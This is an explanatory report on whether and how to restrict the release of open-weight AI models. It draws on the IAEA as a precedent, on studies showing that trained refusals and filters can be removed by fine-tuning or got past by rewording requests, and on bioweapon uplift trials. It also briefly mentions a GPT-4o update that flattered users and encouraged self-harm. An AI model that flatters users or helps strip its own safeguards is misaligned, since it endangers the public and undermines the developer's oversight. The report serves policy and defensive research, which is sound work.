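# International agencies for AI and restrictions on releasing open-weight models

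## What are open-weight models, and what does the IAEA do?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others use the model through a website, app or programming interface that the developer runs. Companies in China, the United States and France have published the weights of very capable models. A company cannot take weights back once it has published them, so governments, developers and researchers disagree over whether the most capable models should be open-weight. The main fear is that people will misuse them to help make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

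The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. It comes up in debates about AI because weights can be sent across borders as easily as any other file, and because people who want an international agency for AI often suggest basing it on the IAEA.

### Weights, training and distillation

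Today's general-purpose models, which can write, translate, program and do much else, are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how an algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. The network processes an example and produces an output, and where the output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is a little better. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode what the model can do.

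Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights). Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download is 1.56 terabytes. That is large for a download, but it fits on an ordinary external hard disk.

Training has two main stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process text, images and other data from across the internet for weeks or months, producing a "base model" with broad knowledge. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers fine-tune their own models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions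 of dollars, while fine-tuning costs a small fraction of that. Anyone who has a model's weights can therefore fine-tune it without paying to develop it.

Distillation is a cheaper way to get similar abilities. A "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning its V3 model on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1, not counting the cost of pre-training V3. Because distillation requires a teacher, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, the highest general capability that any model has reached. But it requires only the teacher's outputs, so it also works on models whose weights are closed. Keeping weights secret therefore only partly protects a model's abilities. In October 2026 the American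 developer Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models and introduced countermeasures, as Zhou (2026) recounts in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

### What a download allows

A customer of a hosted service sends a request and receives an answer. The provider can read the request, refuse it, close the account, or change the model at any time. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, but the fine-tuning runs on the provider's machines and under its rules.

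Someone with the weights needs none of this. They can run the model without an internet connection and keep medical or government records on their own premises. They can adapt it to a language that no large company supports, and examine its internals, which some research into how models work requires. They can also keep using it after the developer changes its terms or goes out of business. The accommodation company Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States, where Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them, the news agency IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). According to the same report, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship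 Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only because an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

Releasing a model's weights gives users more freedom but leaves the developer with less oversight and control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what the developer loses, and its account carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, is a leading Chinese publisher of open-weight models. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, trace abuse to its source, push a fix to every copy, or stop users from training away the model's refusals. Release also cannot be undone, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, can take a model down,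 which deters casual users but does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

A large model is harder to run than to download. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. Tse and colleagues infer that mainly well-resourced actors could misuse the largest open-weight models. That is reasonable, but people can rent chips by the hour, and many open-weight models are far smaller. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, found in *Beyond the binary* that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in mid-2025 were about 400 times the size of others. The dispute over restricting release concerns the largest models.

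### From fully closed to fully open

Companies and newspapers often call all these models "open source", but most of them are not. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the training code, so a user can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what it learned from. Meta's Llama models also come with restrictive licence terms. Specialists still disagree over which components a developer must publish to call a model open source. The distinction matters a good deal for science but much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and to change it.

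Between a model that never leaves the building and one that comes with everything, a developer has several choices.

| Release option | What an outsider can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted access | Send requests through an app or programming interface; with some services, fine-tune on the developer's machines | Who uses the model, what it may answer, when it changes or ends |
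| Vetted access | Use or test the model earlier or more deeply, after approval | Whom to approve, and on what terms |
| Restricted licence | Download, run and alter the model, subject to conditions | A legal claim against anyone who breaks the conditions |
| Free download | Download, run and alter the model for almost any purpose | Almost nothing |
| Fully open | The same, and study or repeat the training from published data and code | Nothing |

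Some releases do not fit a single row. BLOOM, a model from the research collaboration BigScience, came with weights, data and code but also with restrictions on use. Vetted access can also be temporary. A developer may give access first to outside auditors and then to larger and larger groups, so that people can find faults while the developer can still change its plans.

The most important distinction is between vetted access and the restricted licence, because under a restricted licence the weights are already public. A licence can still usefully govern commercial use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Such terms bind companies that have lawyers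 and a reputation to protect, but they will not deter someone planning a mass poisoning. CFG would rather drop the choice between open and closed and let developers move towards openness only as far as they can demonstrate safety, but this does not settle who would judge whether they have done so.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

On 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the United Nations General Assembly in a speech now known as "Atoms for Peace". The agency would work partly as a bank, in which states would deposit some of their fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that power reactors and bombs. It would store this material and put it to peaceful use, which would shrink the stocks available for weapons. According to KAS, a German political foundation, the Soviet Union at first opposed the plan. But negotiators from the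 two Cold War blocs agreed on a founding text, which 81 nations approved in October 1956. IAEA's *History* dates the agency's official birth to 29 July 1957.

The IAEA's founding Statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, gives the agency two tasks. The first is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The second is to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". The first task covers research, training, the exchange of information and the supply of materials and equipment, with special regard for poorer countries. The agency carries out the second through safeguards, a system of declarations, measurements and inspections. This report calls them "nuclear safeguards" to distinguish them from the refusals and filters that developers build into AI models.

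Under its Statute alone, the IAEA applied nuclear safeguards only to what it had supplied or supervised, or where states asked for them. A country that built its own reactors and didn't ask for safeguards had no duty to accept inspection. A general duty came more than ten years later, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Article III of the treaty, quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, requires each party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA, so that the agency can verify that the party is not diverting nuclear energy to explosives. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers took on no such duty. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" are therefore borrowing from both the agency and the treaty that required other member states to accept the agency's inspections.

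Every IAEA member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets yearly, but a smaller Board of Governors carries out the agency's functions. The Statute reserves ten of the Board's seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. The agency reports to the UN General Assembly each year and can take a matter to the Security Council. Its staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. Any company with valuable model weights would want an AI agency to have the same secrecy rule. The IAEA has few inspectors for its task, 350 according to Borchers in *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

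### Why a national rule is not enough

A government can forbid developers on its own territory to publish weights, but it has no such power over developers elsewhere, whose models still reach its citizens. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. Much of this use is hard to track, since a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. The committees also reported that in September an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, now called Z.AI, could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is an American model that had been deemed too dangerous for general release, and on this measure withholding it kept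 that capability from the public for only five months.

National law can still limit access to a published model. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, in Tech Policy Press, points out that most people would have to download a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can reach all of these. This argument is strong for a model like Kimi K3 because of the hardware it demands. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. But a national ban only makes a published model harder to get and run in one country, and does not remove copies from servers and hard disks in other jurisdictions.

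People who use open-weight models depend on release decisions they have no part in. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source and for "security and controllability". Some observers concluded that Chinese releases would continue, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing has not yet settled how to balance the two aims. Whatever it decides, users in Nairobi or Chicago will learn only afterwards what they may download. The United States and China hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to a United Nations scientific panel cited in The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). A common rule would therefore need few governments to agree, though agreement between these two may be difficult.

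Three questions follow. The first is whether anyone should restrict the release of weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that opening some models might enable acute misuse even with safeguards in place, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power. The second is who could impose a restriction, whether developers themselves, national governments or an international agency with some of the IAEA's powers. The third is whether a restriction would work, since weights are files that anyone can copy, which makes them harder to track than the uranium that inspectors can weigh.

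## Why are safeguards weaker once weights are published?

Most of a closed model's safeguards run on the developer's servers, outside the model, so they are not included when someone downloads the weights. The download includes only the safeguards trained into the weights, and users can change those too.

| Layer | On a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model has learned to decline dangerous requests | They come with the download, but users can remove them |
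| Input and output filters | Separate programs scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones | Users need not run them |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse | It ends, unless a company hosts the model for others and watches its own customers |
| Account bans | The developer shuts an abuser out | There is no account to close |
| Later patches | The developer corrects the version that everyone uses | They reach only people who choose to download the new version |
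| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Existing copies go on working |

### What happens to each layer

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the refusals trained into 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters would survive nine kinds of tampering. It counted only attacks that left a model with at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. None of the models withstood every attack. After the attack that worked best on it, each model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that grades how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. In smaller trials, models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were no more resistant. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so well-meaning users can remove safeguards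 by accident, a risk that CFG had pointed out in 2025.

Filters are even easier to remove, because they are separate programs that anyone running the model can leave out. They may still be useful to companies that serve the public. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think filters are well worth publishing alongside a model.

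Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show how developers lose the ability to patch a model once its weights are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month. Governments also lose a way to restrict access when weights are published. In 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's hosted model Fable 5, and Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

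Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that attackers can also get past the filters on hosted models with little effort, by wording their requests cleverly. But the developer of a hosted model can notice the trick and block it for all users.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Safeguards outside the weights are lost once the weights are published, so researchers have tried to build lasting protection into the weights themselves. One approach, tamper-resistant training, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks stop working. Another, unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, for instance by scrambling the model's internal signals whenever a dangerous topic comes up.

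Defences against harmful fine-tuning have a poor record. According to Casper and colleagues, their inventors often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack, the best defences last for several hundred steps, where each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. A well-known method called TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score of one Llama model by 0.12, but the model's general-knowledge score fell from about 0.45 to 0.18, partly because it no longer kept to the answer format. They also rebuilt seven defences, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Careful tuning of the defences did help against a much weaker attack, with only 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On one model, a defence cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That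 may be useful against accidental damage, but it would hardly delay a determined attacker.

Safeguards are weaker once weights are published, probably because a model acquires its knowledge in pre-training and later training mostly changes how it uses that knowledge. A little more training can reverse those changes.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dual-use biology, meaning biology that can serve both medicine and weapons, by removing documents about it from the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The strict filter used keywords alone and removed 8% to 9% of documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the documents flagged by keywords and kept those it classified as harmless. Even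 with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The team then tested the models with exam questions on harmless subjects closely related to bioweapons. When the models had no list of answers to compare, the filtered ones did no better than chance, though their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They resisted relearning this material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid those defences, did not restore the missing knowledge.

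These models were small, weaker than others of their size, and not trained to hold a conversation. The questions tested knowledge of facts, not whether someone could act on them. Filtering also seems to suit precise knowledge better than general behaviour, since models trained without toxic text are not reliably harder to make toxic. Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI screened the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's biology scores matched those of a comparable OpenAI model without the same reduction.

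In 2026, Rathi and Radford made filtering more precise by removing single tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models small enough for such experiments cannot do anything dangerous enough to measure. In their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering set back the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. Token filtering also took 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as a leading unlearning method.

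Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression. At regular intervals during pre-training on filtered text, they adjusted the model so that it became worse at predicting medical documents. A model of about one billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, against 0.10 million after filtering alone. The improvement is twentyfold, but 2 million tokens is only about twenty books' worth of text. (The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* come from larger models and a test of facts, so the figures are not directly comparable.)

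### How the knowledge comes back

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them if a user supplies a textbook chapter or scientific paper that contains them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions drawn from the summaries of biology papers, and filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Adding an unlearning method called circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

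How much this matters depends on how much the model helps a person beyond what the document already provides. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model offers limited help if a search tool can find the information, because a person could then find it without the model. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search the literature better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models with knowledge of a field. However, Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

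Further training can also restore capabilities that were removed by filtering the training data, and a model that already has good general biology needs little of it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the cost in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text, and developers of several such models already leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained its own models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, though most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses. It had almost no effect on their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning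 on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing.

Maiwald and colleagues also re-estimated the cost of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* and arrived at less than $100. Filtering is therefore still cheap to undo, even though it is far harder to undo than other defences. The estimate leaves out the cost of good training material. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, cost its makers more than $200,000, and they expect a dangerous one to require rarer expertise. Suitable material is easier to get for protein models, because the missing sequences come from a standard scientific database. Nobody has yet measured how hard it is to get for chatbots.

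### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data withholds that knowledge from everyone, including virologists with good reasons to ask. A developer who wants one version for the public and another for vetted laboratories would have to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to avoid this, a method called GRAM developed by the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds small groups of extra neurons, called modules, to each layer of a model, with one module for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology, it can use everything it has already learned, but most or all of the new learning happens in the virology module. Deleting that module afterwards removes most of the model's knowledge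 of virology.

The team first tried this on children's stories, where it could make a model forget a chosen topic such as aliens. It then trained a model of 800 million parameters on general text and code plus four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as never training on that subject, and a single training run gave 16 possible combinations of modules. Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning was about as hard as in models trained on filtered data, whereas fine-tuning almost completely reversed the effect of an unlearning method. In further runs from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between having a module and lacking it widened with model size. GRAM also beat filtering when the researchers removed the subject labels from half the training data, which is useful because most real data is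 poorly labelled.

A developer could publish the weights without the modules and keep the complete model in-house. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited the research in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but the method is far from ready for that. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that nobody has tried it at frontier scale or in a production system, that the tests measured how well models predict text rather than what they can do, and that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. A model without its modules also resembles a filtered model, so it can probably relearn a subject about as easily and use information about it from documents it is given.

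In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to make research on lasting safeguards a national priority and share the results with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The United States currently has few safeguards to share that would withstand a competent attacker.

### Testing a release against a determined attacker

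A developer who publishes weights is in effect publishing every model that others can make from them. Testing only the released version can therefore mislead, because a model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero however much it knows. In a better test, the developer first decides what kind of attacker to imitate, including the attacker's skills, money and data. The developer then privately builds the dangerous version such an attacker could make, and compares it with a fixed threshold of dangerous ability and with the open-weight models already available.

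OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had expert knowledge, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They brought gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate close to zero without reducing its ability. For biology, they trained it further on specialist questions and laboratory procedures and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and on biology also with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

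In biology, the altered model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it led on that one by one point. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly equalled o3 and beat DeepSeek's model by about 3 to 5 points. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the capability threshold at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group concluded the altered gpt-oss was also below "High". This finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

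This was a serious test, and in 2025 Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a similar one. Wallace and colleagues admit most of its weaknesses. They fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated what rival models could do and, if anything, overstated what gpt-oss added. But they used a fairly small training set and simple tools, and did not try adding back the biology documents that had been filtered out, so a patient attacker might get further than they did. Nearly all the tests were harmless stand-ins, so it is unclear how much the model would help a real person in a laboratory.

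The comparison also becomes outdated. Later attackers have better tools, better training data and stronger models to learn from, and can apply them all to the same gpt-oss weights released in August 2025. o3 was no longer at the frontier in biology even when the study appeared, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that area. In cybersecurity, every model in OpenAI's study failed the simulated attacks, but little more than a year later the House committees reported that an open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own.

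Wallace and colleagues themselves point out another flaw in comparing each release with its predecessors. If each new open-weight model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases can cross the High threshold even though no single release looks like a large step. They recommend judging absolute risk alongside marginal risk, which requires a developer to say in advance what level of ability it would refuse to publish, even if a competitor had already published a model that capable.

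## How much does AI help someone make a biological weapon?

Anyone attempting a biological attack would have to plan it, acquire materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and release the agent. Failure at any stage ends the attempt. Researchers try to measure uplift, or how much better people do at these tasks with a model's help than without it. Nobody can ethically test the whole sequence, so each study covers one stage or a harmless substitute for it.

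A text model can probably help most with planning, which largely consists of finding and combining information. It can help someone work out what a project needs, but it cannot supply the materials, and some DNA suppliers screen orders. In the laboratory, it can explain a method or suggest why an experiment failed. However, much laboratory skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A text model can help least with releasing the weapon, which is mostly a physical task.

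Because the stages follow one another, small gains can compound. If a model made someone 1.5 times as likely to get through each of four stages, they would be about five times as likely to get through all of them (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). But if they have almost no chance of acquiring the materials, even perfect advice about the other stages would barely raise their overall chance of success.

### Knowledge tests

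The easiest evidence to gather comes from exam questions. In 2025, Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the practical knowledge virologists use when an experiment goes wrong and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In the current format, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With four statements there are 16 possible answers, so random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time, and less often with longer lists. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images.

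The American company Reflection AI published Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on this test and three related ones. The company ran every model through each test three times.

| Test | Questions | Human reference | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (routine laboratory knowledge) | 200 | 33% beats the median expert | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
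| World-Class Biology (advanced research problems) | 96 | 14% beats the average PhD biologist | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | Experts scored 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (laboratory work with pathogens of concern) | 100 | 31% beats the median expert | Beam, 61% |

On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other. A low score on a test like this would be good evidence that a model could not help much, but leading open-weight models no longer score that low.

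But a high score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the test questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

Some newer tests give a model software tools and a task with many steps. Reflection AI used two such tests from SecureBio, both involving computer work with DNA sequences. On a design task, three models succeeded in every attempt that counted, and Beam succeeded in 82%. On a harder task, about the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, the best model, Kimi K3, averaged 46%. A jury of three open-weight models, all among the 13 that Reflection AI was testing, scored this harder task. Each task used only ten sequences, and nobody ordered any DNA.

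A model may refuse to give information it has. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark contains 398 prompts that a model should refuse when the user is an ordinary member of the public, and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the first group, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten models each refused at most 35.9%, so a user could often get answers from them without first training away refusals.

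The open-weight models also answered at least 97% of the harmless prompts. Some hosted models answer far fewer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of them until early November 2026, when the figure rose to about 57%. Strict safeguards therefore make hosted models less useful to ordinary biologists, although the developer can keep adjusting those safeguards.

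### Planning trials

A planning trial measures what people do with a model's answers. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one such trial in January 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan an attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The study is now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much since.

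According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic later ran its own trials, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Because the safeguards were removed, such trials are also relevant to open-weight models. But trials with groups this small can reliably detect only very large effects. In July 2025 the institute listed no such trial for any of the six other developers it reviewed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek.

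The trial was one of several tests that informed Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model reports that the company could not rule out that it would give meaningful help. Bengio and colleagues record that several other developers also released new models with stronger safeguards that year, because their tests could not exclude meaningful help to beginners.

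To test Beam, Reflection AI recruited 20 people who had no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus that scientists have already reconstructed. The model was their only source of information. A specialist graded the plans against 14 criteria. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

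Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because uplift is measured against a group working without AI, and the trial had no such group. It does suggest that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers, but this is uncertain. Beam refuses more dangerous requests than Kimi K3 does, so part of the gap between them may come from refusals that a user could train away. The score of 56 also deserves attention apart from the average. It may have come from luck or unusual persistence, but a security agency would worry about the rare person who succeeds, and a trial of 20 people can't show how rare such people are.

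### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Half of them studied biological subjects. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI.

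From June to August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, so participants had to find methods themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

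The main measure was whether a person completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Success rates on the individual tasks did not differ significantly either.

Weaker evidence suggests that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap in success was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the first into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a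 plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The records of what participants typed help explain why the models did not help more. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show physical technique. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

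### What a trial of 153 people can miss

"No significant difference" does not mean "no difference". Dividing the AI group's completion rate by the internet group's gives a risk ratio of 0.79, so AI users did slightly worse. The 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, its two ends give:

- 6.6% × 0.24 = 1.6%, or about one person in 60
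- 6.6% × 2.62 = 17.2%, or about one person in six

The result is therefore compatible with AI making beginners much less likely to finish, or more than twice as likely. With five finishers in the internet group, a benefit would have been statistically significant under Hong and colleagues' test only if at least 13 of the 77 AI users had finished, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate.

Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's power, the chance that a trial of this size detects a real effect. They expressed the effect in odds, the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. In the internet group the odds were 5 to 71, or 0.070. Doubling them gives 0.141, which corresponds to a completion rate of 0.141 ÷ 1.141, or 12.3%.

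| If AI really changed the odds of finishing by | Completion rate with AI | Expected finishers among 77 | Chance of detecting the effect | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 12.3% | 9 or 10 | 36% | 64% |
| A factor of 3 | 17.4% | 13 | 73% | 27% |

A trial like this would miss a real doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With 150 participants, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that gap. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than expected, and only nine people finished, so one or two people could noticeably change the result.

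The trial would still have clearly revealed a large effect. If the models of mid-2025 had made beginners ten times as likely to finish, about 50 of the 77 would have done so. The trial is therefore strong evidence that those models could not turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist within two months, but it provides little evidence about whether they somewhat increase a small chance of success.

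### What developers conclude

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones, which would require a model to substitute for very scarce expertise. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

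Anthropic releases its strongest models in two versions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its extra safeguards block certain work in biology and cybersecurity.

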